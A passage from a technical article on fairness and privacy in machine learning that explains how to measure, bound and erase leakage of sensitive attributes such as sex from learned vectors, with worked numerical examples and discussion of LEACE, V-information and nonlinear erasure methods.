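| Uses the flag and names the likelier group | 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.364 bits |
| Uses the flag and names B for everyone flagged | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.364 bits |

Accuracy does not show the leak in the second row, and in the third it falls below the score for a constant guess. Balanced accuracy shows the leak only if the adversary predicts B often enough. This can be ensured by giving both groups equal total weight in training, as Chhaglani did, or by choosing the cut-off on the validation set. The AUC needs no cut-off because it depends only on how the adversary ranks people.

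Cross-entropy measures the quality of the probabilities themselves. It is the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the adversary gave to the person's true group, so lower is better. Here the flag removes about 0.1 bits of uncertainty per person. Overconfidence raises cross-entropy, so an adversary that gives probabilities of 99.9% and is wrong one time in ten can score worse than a constant guess even when its ranking is good. A high cross-entropy is therefore a sign of privacy only if the AUC is also low.

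These measures are all averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people. If the vectors identified ten of the 100 people in B with certainty but gave no information about anyone else, balanced accuracy would be only 55%. Jayaraman and Evans argue that people with the rarer value often have the most to lose, and that testers should check whether an attacker can confidently identify some of them. They measure the share of correct answers among the attacker's most confident guesses, which would be 100% for those ten.

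### How much of the score is luck?

An adversary that guesses at random between two equal groups will rarely score exactly 50%. On *n* independent people, the standard error of its accuracy, which is the typical distance from 50%, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*).

For 10,000 people, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, and two standard errors give the one-point margin used earlier for the tweets. Unequal groups make the result less precise. If 9,000 of the people belong to one group and 1,000 to the other, the standard error of balanced accuracy at chance is 0.83 points, the same as for 3,600 people split equally.

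The formula assumes that each example is a separate piece of evidence. Elazar and Goldberg's gender and age labels came from 436 Twitter users, who contributed up to 1,000 tweets each, and the test set had 10,000 tweets. If an adversary mistakes one woman for a man because of her style, it will probably make the same mistake on her other tweets. Let ρ be the correlation between being right about one tweet and being right about another by the same author, and *m* the number of test tweets per author, which is about 23 if all 436 contributed equally. The 10,000 tweets are then worth

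10,000 / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| ρ | Equivalent number of independent tweets | Standard error at chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.5 points |
| 0.1 | about 3,100 | 0.9 points |
| 0.5 | about 840 | 1.7 points |
| 1 | 436 | 2.4 points |

After ordinary censoring, the scores of 58.5% for gender and 57.3% for age are at least three standard errors above chance, even in the last row. The lowest scores after training against stronger adversaries, 54.1% for gender and 53.2% for age, would be less than two standard errors above chance. The evidence that ordinary censoring left a leak is therefore solid, but it is less clear whether the best-censored encoders still leaked, or which of them leaked least. Keeping authors apart would make the shortage worse, because a tenth of the authors is only about 44 people, and with ρ at 1 the standard error would be 7.5 points.

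The correction also matters outside privacy. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that accounting for repeated answers to the same question can more than triple the standard error. The tester can estimate the standard error without knowing ρ by drawing people at random from the test set, with replacement and with all their records, recomputing the score, and repeating this a thousand times. The standard deviation of the thousand scores is the estimate.

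The spread across seeds reflects chance in training and splitting, not differences between people, because the people stay the same. Chhaglani averaged over 20 random splits, which makes the average steadier, but the data still come from only five speakers.

### Permutation tests and two-sample tests

A permutation test is another way to check whether the adversary's score could be due to luck. The tester shuffles the sensitive labels among the people to break the link between the vectors and the attribute, scores the adversary on the shuffled labels, and repeats this many times. If the real score is higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones, luck is an unlikely explanation. The p-value is the share of all scores, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one.

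*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two-sample testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2016) describes two versions of the label-shuffling test. The first trains the adversary once and shuffles only the test labels. The second shuffles all the labels and trains a new adversary after each shuffle. Both keep the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any sample size, and Kim and colleagues expect the second to detect more. If the tester chose among several adversaries by looking at their test scores, the tester has to repeat that choice in each shuffled run.

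When each person has several records, the tester must shuffle labels by person, giving all of a person's records the same new label. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, use this to detect a faulty split. If the same people appear in the training and test sets, an adversary can memorise each person's shuffled label and so beat chance. If the split is by person, scores on shuffled labels centre on chance. Shuffling by person allows few distinct labellings when there are few people. With five speakers, two of them women, there are only ten, so even a perfect score cannot have a p-value below 0.1.

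Shuffling can also replace balancing. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) proposes shuffling group labels separately among people with positive outcomes and people with negative outcomes. In the bank's 80/20 data, this keeps the link between sex and repayment but removes any other link between sex and the vectors. If an adversary can predict repayment from the vectors with 90% accuracy, adversaries retrained on the shuffled labels will score about 74%, so the score on the real labels has to beat 74% rather than 50%.

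The leakage test is a classifier two-sample test, a method for deciding whether two sets of data, here the men's vectors and the women's vectors, come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, follow the same steps as the leakage test and then calculate how likely a held-out accuracy at least as high as the one observed would be if the distributions were the same. For large test sets, they use a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4*n*), the square of the standard error above. A score of 51% on 10,000 independent people has a one-sided p-value of about 0.02.

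A significant result is evidence that the vectors and the attribute are dependent. The leak may still be very small, since an accuracy of 50.1% on a million people is two standard errors above chance. An insignificant result is much weaker evidence of independence, because the test can miss a real leak. Lopez-Paz and Oquab write "accept" for such a result, but explain in a footnote that they mean "fail to reject". If the adversary's true accuracy is 51% and the tester allows 5% false alarms, their formula for the test's power (the probability that it detects a real difference) gives 64% with 10,000 test examples and only 16% with 1,000.

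Testing on more people gives a more precise score but a weaker adversary, because fewer people are left for training. A test designed for one specific kind of difference can detect it with less data. Kim and colleagues calculate that a common linear classifier needs about 1.8 times as much data as the corresponding classical test to detect a difference between the averages of two bell-shaped distributions. They recommend such tailored tests when data is scarce and the tester knows what difference to look for, and classifiers when data is plentiful and the difference could take any form.

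They also prove that the classifier test will eventually detect any difference if the classifier's true accuracy stays above 50% by some fixed amount as the data grows. Whether the accuracy stays above 50% in this way depends on the kind of adversary. A logistic regression, for example, would have an AUC of about 0.5 on the prototype probabilities described earlier (0 or 1 for men and 0.5 for women), however many people the tester added.

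## What does the adversary's accuracy prove?

A fresh adversary's score proves that the vectors leak at least that much. To prove that they leak no more, the producer would need the score of the best possible adversary. That score would also limit how unequally any lender could treat the two groups. To see how far apart the two scores can be, suppose the bank's encoder produces one of only three values instead of fifty numbers, and the applicants are distributed as follows.

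| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Women | 20% | 60% | 20% |

These shares describe the whole population of applicants, so luck plays no part in the scores below.

### The best possible adversary

Guessing "man" for everyone with the low value correctly classifies 40% of all men, while guessing "woman" correctly classifies 20% of all women. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies for the two groups, so the adversary does best by guessing, for each value, the group with the larger share of its members there. It guesses "man" for low and high and "woman" for middle, which is right for 80% of men and 60% of women. Its balanced accuracy is 70%, the highest any rule can achieve.

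The optimal adversary works the same way for any encoder: it names the group in which the vector is likelier. If p₀(*z*) and p₁(*z*) are the probabilities of the vector *z* among men and among women, its balanced accuracy is

BA\* = ½ Σ max(p₀(*z*), p₁(*z*)),

where the sum runs over all possible vectors (for continuous vectors, an integral over densities replaces it).

This score depends only on how far apart the two distributions are. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the shares of men and women that any set of vectors can contain. In the example, the set "low or high" contains 80% of men and 40% of women, so TV is 0.4. The same number comes from adding up the differences and halving the total:

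TV = ½ Σ |p₀(*z*) − p₁(*z*)| = ½ (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.4.

The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the distance between them. Since each group's probabilities add up to 1, the sum of the maxima is 1 + TV, and therefore

BA\* = ½ + TV/2.

The optimal adversary's accuracy ranges from 50% when the two distributions are identical (total variation distance 0) to 100% when they don't overlap (total variation distance 1).

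The optimal adversary guesses the group in which the vector is more likely, which may not be the group the person probably belongs to. If 90% of the applicants were men, three quarters of the people with the middle value would be men, but the optimal adversary would still guess "woman" for them. Madras and colleagues average their adversary's loss within each group because ordinary cross-entropy can lead the adversary to learn the wrong rule on unbalanced data like this.

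### From guesses to loans

No downstream classifier can have a demographic parity gap larger than 2·BA\* − 1. The proof again reads "approved" as "man" and "rejected" as "woman". If a lender approves a share *m* of the men and a smaller share *w* of the women, these guesses have a balanced accuracy of

(*m* + 1 − *w*)/2 = ½ + (*m* − *w*)/2.

The lender's gap is *m* − *w*, so it equals twice this balanced accuracy minus 1. The optimal adversary scores at least as well as these guesses, and so

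gap ≤ 2·BA\* − 1 = TV.

If the lender favours women, swapping the two labels gives the same result. The argument also covers lenders that decide partly at random.

In the example the limit is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, and a lender can reach it by approving everybody with a low or high value, which approves 80% of men and 40% of women. The same method works for any adversary, because a lender can approve everyone the adversary labels "man". A fresh adversary predicted race from Elazar and Goldberg's censored tweet vectors with 56.0% accuracy. This proves that someone could build a classifier with a gap of about 12 points, but not that an ordinary user would.

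Jovanović and colleagues credit the bound to three papers. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) linked unequal outcomes to the balanced error rate, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) proved the bound for every decision made from a representation and showed that it is tight, meaning some decision rule reaches it. Madras and colleagues used the bound to justify adversarial training and extended it to equalised odds.

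A later paper, *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), instead defines the optimal adversary as the downstream model with the largest parity gap. It proves that the gap equals the absolute covariance between the decision and the attribute, divided by the variance of the attribute. With equal numbers of men and women, the covariance for the worst lender in the example is 0.1 and the variance of the attribute is 0.25, so the gap is again 0.4.

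### Differences and ratios

The bound limits the difference between two approval rates, but American employment law often uses their ratio. Under the "80% rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a selection process is suspect if the disadvantaged group's success rate is less than 80% of the other group's. Feldman and colleagues found that when a process violates this rule, the attribute can be predicted with a balanced error of at most ½ − β/8, where β is the share of the disadvantaged group that succeeds. If hardly anyone succeeds, β is close to zero and the error can be close to 50%, so a process can severely violate the rule even when the adversary barely does better than guessing.

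Suppose another encoder gives one particular vector to 1% of men and 0.1% of women, and its vectors reveal nothing else about sex. The optimal adversary's balanced accuracy is only 50.45%. If a lender approves only people with that vector, the approval rates differ by only 0.9 percentage points, but women are approved at a tenth of the rate of men. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) states more generally that a high balanced error is necessary but not sufficient to rule out such ratios.

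McNamara and colleagues give the exact limit, which depends on the most lopsided vector rather than an average over all vectors. In the three-value example, that vector is the middle value, held by 20% of men and 60% of women. A lender that approves only people with that value approves men at a third of the rate for women. A producer who has promised to respect the 80% rule therefore cannot rely on balanced accuracy alone.

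### When the true outcome matters

The three-value encoder might leak sex only because it reveals who will repay. Suppose that everyone with a low or high value would repay and everyone with the middle value would default. Then 80% of men and 40% of women would repay, and the adversary's 70% accuracy comes entirely from predicting repayment. Among people who would repay, half the men and half the women have the low value and the rest have the high one, so the vector reveals nothing more about sex once repayment is known. Every lender that uses this encoder satisfies equalised odds, but a lender that predicts repayment perfectly still has a parity gap of 0.4.

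For equalised odds, the adversary also sees the true outcome *y*. Let BA\*(*y*) be the optimal adversary's balanced accuracy among people with outcome *y*. Repeating the earlier proof within each outcome, as Madras and colleagues do, gives

gap among repayers + gap among defaulters ≤ [2·BA\*(repay) − 1] + [2·BA\*(default) − 1].

In this example, both balanced accuracies are 50%, so the right-hand side is zero. For equal opportunity, only the gap and the score among repayers matter.

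The adversary must be given the outcome because the approval gaps among repayers and among defaulters can point in opposite directions and cancel. The imaginary lender that chose men with care and women badly approved 40% of each group, so its decisions alone reveal nothing about sex. But every approved repayer is a man and every approved defaulter is a woman, so an adversary that is also given the outcomes scores 83% within each outcome. The approval gap is two thirds in favor of men among repayers and two thirds in favor of women among defaulters.

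### Why a trained adversary cannot prove safety

All these limits use the optimal adversary, which a tester can rarely find. If the representation has only three possible values, the tester can count the men and women at each one. If it consists of fifty real numbers, hardly any two applicants share a vector, so the tester would have to estimate two distributions in fifty dimensions, one for men and one for women. Jovanović and colleagues call this intractable for neural-network encoders. They point out that many papers state a bound in terms of the optimal adversary and then use a small neural network instead.

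With that substitution, the formula gives a lower bound on the maximum gap instead of the maximum itself. An adversary that can only draw one threshold across the three values and assign one group to each side cannot separate the middle value from both of the others. At best, it guesses "man" for low and "woman" for middle and high, which is right for 40% of men and 80% of women, so its balanced accuracy is 60%. A producer who put 60% into the formula would report a maximum gap of 0.2, but a lender could then approve people with low and high values and produce a gap of 0.4.

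For any trained adversary *h*, the correct order is

2·BA(*h*) − 1 ≤ 2·BA\* − 1 = largest possible gap.

The adversary's measured accuracy gives a lower bound on the leakage, but a claim of safety needs an upper bound. One successful adversary is enough to prove a leak, as long as a confidence bound accounts for chance in the finite test set. Proving safety would require showing that no possible rule could extract the information from the vectors. How much the measured accuracy underestimates the leakage depends on the family of adversaries that the tester allows.

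Politis and Pappas (2026) give an example of this asymmetry in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*. They re-examined attempts to protect text while a user's device and a remote server train a language model together. One set of experiments needed 24 probes to check 19 configurations, but only four passed preliminary checks that they worked at all. Those four were still enough to prove leaks in 13 configurations. Fixing the other 20 could have revealed more leaks, but it could not have cleared any of the 13. When a working probe finds nothing, Politis and Pappas record a "non-detection" and do not treat it as a limit on leakage.

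McNamara and colleagues add that whoever runs the test may have a reason to prefer a weak adversary. A data user who cares only about accurate predictions can make a representation look fair by reporting that a poor learner failed to discriminate with it.

The optimal adversary can also be a stricter standard than the producer needs. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) tried to hide gender in the vectors that face-recognition systems store, while keeping them accurate enough to recognise people. The strongest of their four kinds of attacker scored at most 52.5%, so the largest parity gap these attacks prove possible is 5 points. But an adversary with no limits could recognise each face and look up that person's gender in a list. Öztürk and colleagues prove that if a vector identifies a person with certainty, it cannot be independent of an attribute that is fixed for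 each person. They therefore split the data by person, so their result does not cover people the attacker already has on file.

### Measuring the leak in bits

The adversary's cross-entropy gives another lower bound on the leak. The entropy of the sensitive attribute *S* measures how uncertain its value is before anyone sees the vector *Z*:

H(*S*) = −Σ p(*s*) log₂ p(*s*).

With equal numbers of men and women, this is 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(*S*|*Z*) is the average uncertainty that remains after someone has seen the vector and worked out the correct probabilities. Mutual information is the difference:

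I(*Z*;*S*) = H(*S*) − H(*S*|*Z*).

The mutual information is zero exactly when the vector and the attribute are independent. In the example, 60% of applicants have a low or high value. Two thirds of them are men, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The other 40% have the middle value, and three quarters of them are women, which leaves 0.811 bits. The average is 0.6 × 0.918 + 0.4 × 0.811 ≈ 0.88 bits, so the vector reveals about 0.12 bits of information on an applicant's sex.

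A trained adversary gives its own probabilities *q*, which may differ from the correct ones, *p*. Its expected cross-entropy exceeds H(*S*|*Z*) by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from *p* to *q*, averaged over the vectors. This divergence measures the cost in bits of using the wrong probabilities, and it is never negative. Therefore

H(*S*) − cross-entropy = I(*Z*;*S*) − average KL(*p* ‖ *q*) ≤ I(*Z*;*S*).

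The left-hand side is a lower bound on the mutual information and equals it only if the adversary's probabilities are exactly right. *PASS* (2025) uses this equation to explain why adversarial training fails against new attackers. The encoder learns to reduce the information that its training adversary detects, but any amount of undetected information can remain in the KL term, and a stronger attacker can exploit it.

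Different adversaries find very different amounts of information in the same three values.

| Adversary | Balanced accuracy | Cross-entropy | Lower bound on information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone a 50% chance of being a man | 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.00 bits |
| Uses one threshold, with the correct probability on each side | 60% | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Optimal guesses, with the correct probabilities | 70% | 0.88 bits | 0.12 bits |
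| Optimal guesses, each made with 99% confidence | 70% | 2.00 bits | −1.00 bits |

The overconfident adversary in the last row guesses as well as possible, but its bound is worthless, since mutual information cannot be negative.

A logistic regression on the position of the value (1, 2 or 3) would end up in the first row, because the average position is 2 for both sexes. Politis and Pappas describe a much larger failure of this kind in a neural estimator of mutual information that also gives only a lower bound. If the estimator's network outputs zero for every input, the estimate is zero, even when the vector is an exact copy of a secret with 256 equally likely values and so reveals all 8 bits of it.

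### From bits back to the parity gap

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) prove in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* that a small amount of mutual information guarantees a small parity gap. Earlier papers usually relied on the fact that processing a vector cannot add information, so a lender's decision contains no more information about sex than the vector does. Gupta and colleagues object that this fact alone does not show how large the gap can be.

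Their proof links the gap to mutual information through the distance between the distributions of men's and women's vectors. A large gap requires these distributions to be far apart. Mutual information is the average KL divergence of each group's distribution from the distribution of all applicants, weighted by group size. By known inequalities, this average must be large when the two groups' distributions are far apart. So a large gap implies a lot of mutual information, and an upper limit on the information also sets an upper limit on the gap.

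For equal groups, the simplest of these inequalities gives

gap ≤ √(2·I),

with I measured in nats (1 bit is about 0.693 nats). The example has 0.086 nats, so the gap can be at most 0.42, close to the true maximum of 0.40. The formula that Gupta and colleagues print gives a looser limit of 0.83. Their proof compares the gap with Σ |p₀(*z*) − p₁(*z*)|, which is twice the total variation distance, although no gap can exceed that distance itself.

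McNamara and colleagues had already derived a limit from the conditional entropy H(*S*|*Z*), which gives 0.41 in the example. This limit is much looser when the groups differ in size. If 90% of applicants are men, it allows a gap of 0.89 even when every applicant has the same vector and no lender can tell them apart. The limit from Gupta and colleagues is correctly zero in that case.

All of these formulas require the true mutual information or an upper bound on it, but an adversary's cross-entropy gives only a lower bound. The threshold adversary gives a lower bound of 0.035 bits. Putting that into the square-root formula gives a maximum gap of 0.22, but the real maximum is 0.40.

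Gupta and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiments. Some adversarially trained encoders produced vectors from which a classifier could not predict the attribute. The researchers then applied standard scaling, a routine step that shifts and stretches each number in the vector so that they all have the same average and spread. After that, a classifier no more complex than the original training adversary could predict the attribute easily. Scaling is reversible, so it changes neither the mutual information nor the optimal adversary's score. The unscaled vectors therefore already contained the information, but in a form that the first classifier failed to use.

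To get a bound in the right direction, Gupta and colleagues use an encoder that adds random noise and split the leak into two parts. If *X* is the original record,

I(*Z*;*S*) = I(*Z*;*X*) − I(*Z*;*X*|*S*).

The first term is everything the vector reveals about the record, and the subtracted term is what it reveals to someone who already knows the person's sex. Jovanović and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the first term by comparing the encoder's noisy outputs with a fixed bell-shaped distribution. They calculate a lower bound on the subtracted term using a model that learns to match vectors to records. Subtracting the lower bound from the upper bound gives an upper bound on the leak. The researchers do not count the result as a guarantee for a particular finite dataset, because the training data provide only estimates of the averages in these bounds.

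## How does the result depend on the kind of adversary allowed?

In the three-value example, a logistic regression on the position of the value finds no information about sex, a rule with one threshold finds 0.03 bits, and the optimal adversary finds 0.12 bits. We can treat the first two figures as underestimates of the third, or we can treat each figure as correct for its own kind of adversary. The second view is reasonable because a lender who only uses logistic regression cannot exploit information that only another kind of model can extract. On the second view, a leakage figure is incomplete unless it is reported with the family of adversaries it applies to.

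### Information that a family can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this view into a definition. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all logistic regressions or all neural networks of one architecture. Each predictor takes a vector and returns a probability for every value of the attribute. Let H_V(S|Z) be the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach when it sees the vector, and H_V(S) the lowest it can reach without the vector. The V-information is the difference:

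I_V(Z → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z).

The family must satisfy a condition called "optional ignorance", which means that it includes predictors that ignore the vector and give everyone the same probabilities. Without this condition, the best prediction could be worse with the vector than without it, and the V-information could be negative. Logistic regressions and ordinary neural network classifiers satisfy the condition because they ignore their input when the weights on it are zero. For them, H_V(S) is the ordinary entropy of the attribute, and V-information is the lower bound on mutual information from the previous section, calculated for the best member of the family. Enlarging the family never lowers this bound, and the family of all possible predictors gives the mutual information.

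Mutual information is hard to estimate from high-dimensional data. Xu and colleagues prove that a tester can estimate V-information with a known margin of error if the family of adversaries is not too flexible. The margin applies in both directions, so the tester could in principle state an upper limit on what any adversary in the family can extract, but in practice the margin is wide. If every adversary gives each group a probability of at least 1%, the part of the margin that depends only on sample size is already 0.36 bits for 10,000 people at 95% confidence, and a representation can reveal at most 1 bit about sex. The tester must also find the adversary in the family that performs best on the data, which is feasible for logistic regression but hard to guarantee for a neural network.

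### Why processing can increase it

Nothing computed from a vector alone can have more mutual information with sex than the vector has. This rule, the data processing inequality, does not hold for V-information. If we number low, middle and high as 1, 2 and 3, then replace each number with its squared distance from 2, low and high both become 1 and middle becomes 0. A logistic regression extracts no information about sex from the original numbers, but it extracts all 0.12 bits from the new ones.

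Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the plain text, though a language-processing model can use almost none of it until someone decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing makes existing information more usable without adding any.

So even if logistic regression scores low on the bank's released vectors, a firm that squares a few of the numbers first could still score high. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a representation that encodes something in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information but low usable information.

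The rescaling experiment by Gupta and colleagues shows that a family can also contain good predictors that training fails to find. A tester's score depends on the training procedure as well as the family, so reports should describe both.

### Training against one family and attacking with another

Adversarial censoring lowers V-information for the training adversary's family. Xu and colleagues tested whether the protection extends to other families. They used three kinds of adversary: a distance-weighted vote of the training examples, a two-layer network and a three-layer network. They trained encoders against each kind on income, credit and health data, then attacked the resulting vectors with all three.

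Each kind of attacker usually extracted the least from the vectors of encoders trained against that same kind. One encoder trained against the voting rule mixed the groups' vectors more evenly, as intended, but a two-layer network still predicted the attribute from them with an AUC of 0.857. A producer who tested only with another voting rule would have missed most of that leak.

### Removing what linear predictors can use

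Some researchers seek a proof of protection only against linear predictors, which score each vector with a weighted sum of its numbers. Their methods edit finished vectors, so they don't require retraining the encoder.

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection in 2020. It starts by training a linear classifier to predict the attribute. The classifier's weights *w* define a direction, and the method deletes each vector's component along it:

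z ← z − (w·z / w·w) w.

That classifier now gives everyone the same score. Another classifier may still succeed using a different direction, so the method trains one, deletes its direction too, and repeats this until linear classifiers do no better than guessing.

Nullspace projection can take dozens of rounds and remove much useful information. *LEACE* (2023) describes an attempt to remove parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the vectors of BERT, a widely used text encoder. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common class. The paper's own method, also called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), removed 17 dimensions without repeated rounds.

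LEACE relies on the theorem that no linear predictor can beat a constant one under any convex loss if and only if all groups have the same mean vector. A loss is convex if its average over several scores is never lower than its value at the average score. Cross-entropy and squared error are both convex.

To prove one direction, suppose the men's vectors and the women's vectors both average to *m*, and a predictor gives each vector z the score w·z + b. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss on men is at least the loss at their average score, w·m + b. The same holds for women, who have the same average score. A predictor that gives everyone the score w·m + b therefore does at least as well.

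For the other direction, suppose the means μ₁ for men and μ₀ for women differ. The best constant predictor under cross-entropy gives everyone a probability π of being a man, where π is the share of men. If its weights start to move away from zero, the slope of the loss is

−π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀).

This is not zero, so a small step towards μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, and some linear predictor beats the constant one.

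The theorem also explains why nullspace projection is slow. A classifier's weights take account of correlations between the numbers in the vector, so they rarely point exactly along the difference between the means. Deleting their direction leaves some of that difference behind. Equalising the means directly solves the problem in one step. There are many ways to do so, and LEACE picks the one that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance. With two groups, the formula reduces to

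z′ = z − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ,

where δ = μ₁ − μ₀, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. The fraction is proportional to a linear regression's guess at the person's sex, measured from its average. LEACE subtracts that multiple of the difference between the means.

An example with two numbers, similar to one in *LEACE*, shows the benefit. Let *a* be +1 or −1, independent of sex, let *s* be +1 for men and −1 for women, and let the vector be (*a*, *a* + *s*). The means for men and women differ only in the second number. Setting that number to zero for everyone would equalise the means but also destroy a copy of *a*. LEACE uses the first number to remove only the part of the second that is due to sex, which gives (*a*, *a*). The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for setting the second number to zero.

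The paper also tested the method on BERT vectors of short professional biographies. After erasure, logistic regression could not predict gender better than chance, while accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### What equal means leave behind

In the three-value example, the average position is 2 for both sexes, so LEACE would change nothing. A single threshold still reaches 60% balanced accuracy, and a nonlinear rule that singles out the middle value reaches 70%.

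The threshold result is consistent with the theorem. A threshold on a weighted sum is what most people mean by a linear classifier, but the theorem does not cover one chosen for its accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. It depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls. Suppose every man has the value 1, 99% of women have 0, and the other 1% have 100. Both means are 1, so the best logistic regression gives everyone the same probability. A rule that guesses "man" when the value is above 0.5 is right about every man and 99% of women, for a balanced accuracy of 99.5%. A decision tree would find that rule with its first split.

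The same distinction affects fairness. *LEACE* states that equal means give every linear classifier "statistical parity", by which it means equal average scores. In the three-value example, a lender who approves only applicants with the low value approves 40% of men and 20% of women, even though their average scores are equal. In the biographies, a profession classifier retrained on the erased vectors recognised men and women in the same profession at rates that differed by an average of 0.158 across professions, down from 0.198 before erasure. Part of the reason is that LEACE equalised the overall means but not necessarily the means within each profession.

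The theorem's guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. He and colleagues applied LEACE to photographs of celebrities encoded by four image models. A logistic regression trained and scored on the fitting data had an AUC of exactly 0.5, but the theorem guarantees this, so it isn't evidence about other people. On new people, linear attackers reached AUCs of 0.538 to 0.554, because means estimated from a sample are slightly off. Testing only linear attackers would have suggested that almost no information was left, but neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903.

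Equalising the means can even create a leak. Suppose the vector is a single number, 1 for applicants who would repay and 0 for the rest. Suppose also that 80% of men but only 20% of women would repay. A producer who knows each applicant's sex could subtract the average for that sex, which is 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women. The men's values become 0.2 and −0.8, and the women's become 0.8 and −0.2. Both means are now zero, but each of the four values belongs to only one sex, so the vector reveals every applicant's sex. Before the subtraction, it revealed only what repayment itself reveals about sex.

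He et al. found this effect in chest X-rays, using a published method that subtracts the part of each vector that a regression on the sensitive attribute explains. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the method raised a neural network's AUC for detecting a chest tube by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unedited vectors. LEACE cannot add information this way because, once fitted, it applies the same formula to every vector without using the person's sex.

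### Kernels, and classifiers with more than two answers

Linear erasure can be extended by applying it to a longer list of features that replaces each vector and includes nonlinear features, such as squares and products. Kernel methods can do this even when the lists are infinitely long, because they need only a kernel, which is a function that gives the similarity of any two lists. Ravfogel and colleagues tried kernel erasure in 2022. *LEACE* cites their study and another as finding that erasure fitted with one kernel does not generalise well to other kernels.

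Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that linear erasure on a list of features stops only adversaries that are linear in those features. Others can still exploit nonlinear patterns among them. For example, let *u* be −1, 0 or 1 for the three values low, middle and high, and use the features *u* and *u*². The mean of *u* is 0 for both sexes, but the mean of *u*² is 0.8 for men and 0.4 for women. The two features are uncorrelated, so LEACE replaces *u*² with a constant and leaves *u* unchanged. An adversary can then recover everything the erasure removed by squaring *u*.

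A user's model may do something similar without anyone intending it. In 2023, Ravfogel and colleagues studied log-linear guardedness, where the predictors are logistic regressions, including multiclass ones. These models compute a linear score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities. A footnote in *LEACE* cites this work for the warning that these probabilities can leak the erased attribute to a second classifier that takes them as input.

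Suppose a firm uses a three-class model with scores −3*u*, 1 and 3*u* to offer each applicant one of three credit cards. Applicants with the low value of *u* get the first card, those with the middle value get the second, and those with the high value get the third. Anyone who sees which card a person received can guess "woman" for the second card and "man" for the others, with 70% balanced accuracy. A linear model that chooses between two cards can only split the three values at one point, so guessing sex from its decisions gives at most 60% balanced accuracy. The three-class model's decisions therefore reveal more about sex, although both models are linear in *u*.

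### Attempts to erase nonlinear information

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes erasure against nonlinear predictors as "largely an open problem". Its method learns a projection meant to give the erased vectors the same distribution in every group, not just the same mean.

Akbari and colleagues measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC adds up the squared strengths of the links between pairs of functions, one of the vector and one of the attribute, whose values vary together. For a sufficiently rich kernel, HSIC is zero only if the vector and the attribute are independent, in which case no adversary of any kind can succeed. Their method, Obliviator, trains an encoder to reduce HSIC with the attribute while preserving information about the task. It then rearranges the encoder's output to make the task information easier to extract, and repeats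 both steps several times.

To check the result, a nonlinear adversary was trained to extract gender from biography representations after gender erasure, and its internal vectors were plotted. Men and women in the same profession still formed distinguishable clusters when earlier nonlinear methods were used for the erasure, but the clusters overlapped with Obliviator.

HSIC rules out leakage to every adversary only when its population value is exactly zero. With a finite sample, the estimate has to give more weight to smooth functions, because a jagged enough function can fit chance patterns even in independent data. If an encoder stored sex in the seventh decimal place of one number, an HSIC estimate with an ordinary smooth kernel would barely change, but anyone who knew where to look could recover it. The choice of kernel therefore reintroduces a restriction on the adversary, though a less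 visible one.

Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, use a different measure with a similar limitation. Their Wasserstein dependency measure considers only functions whose output changes no faster than their input. They prefer it to mutual information, which is intractable in most realistic cases. When applied to final decisions, it equals a weighted sum of demographic parity gaps. For vectors, a small value is weaker evidence of low leakage, because dividing every number by 1,000 makes the measure tiny, but an adversary can multiply the numbers back.

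Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove a guarantee with no restriction on the adversary. Their encoder turns an existing representation *X* into an erased vector *Z*, and a decoder tries to rebuild *X* from *Z* together with the attribute *S*. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises HSIC between *Z* and *S*. If *Z* is independent of *S* and the rebuilding is perfect, then *Z* keeps all the information in *X* except what concerns *S*. For discrete variables, and assuming that *X* determines *S*, the argument takes one line:

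I(X;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S) = 0 + H(X|S).

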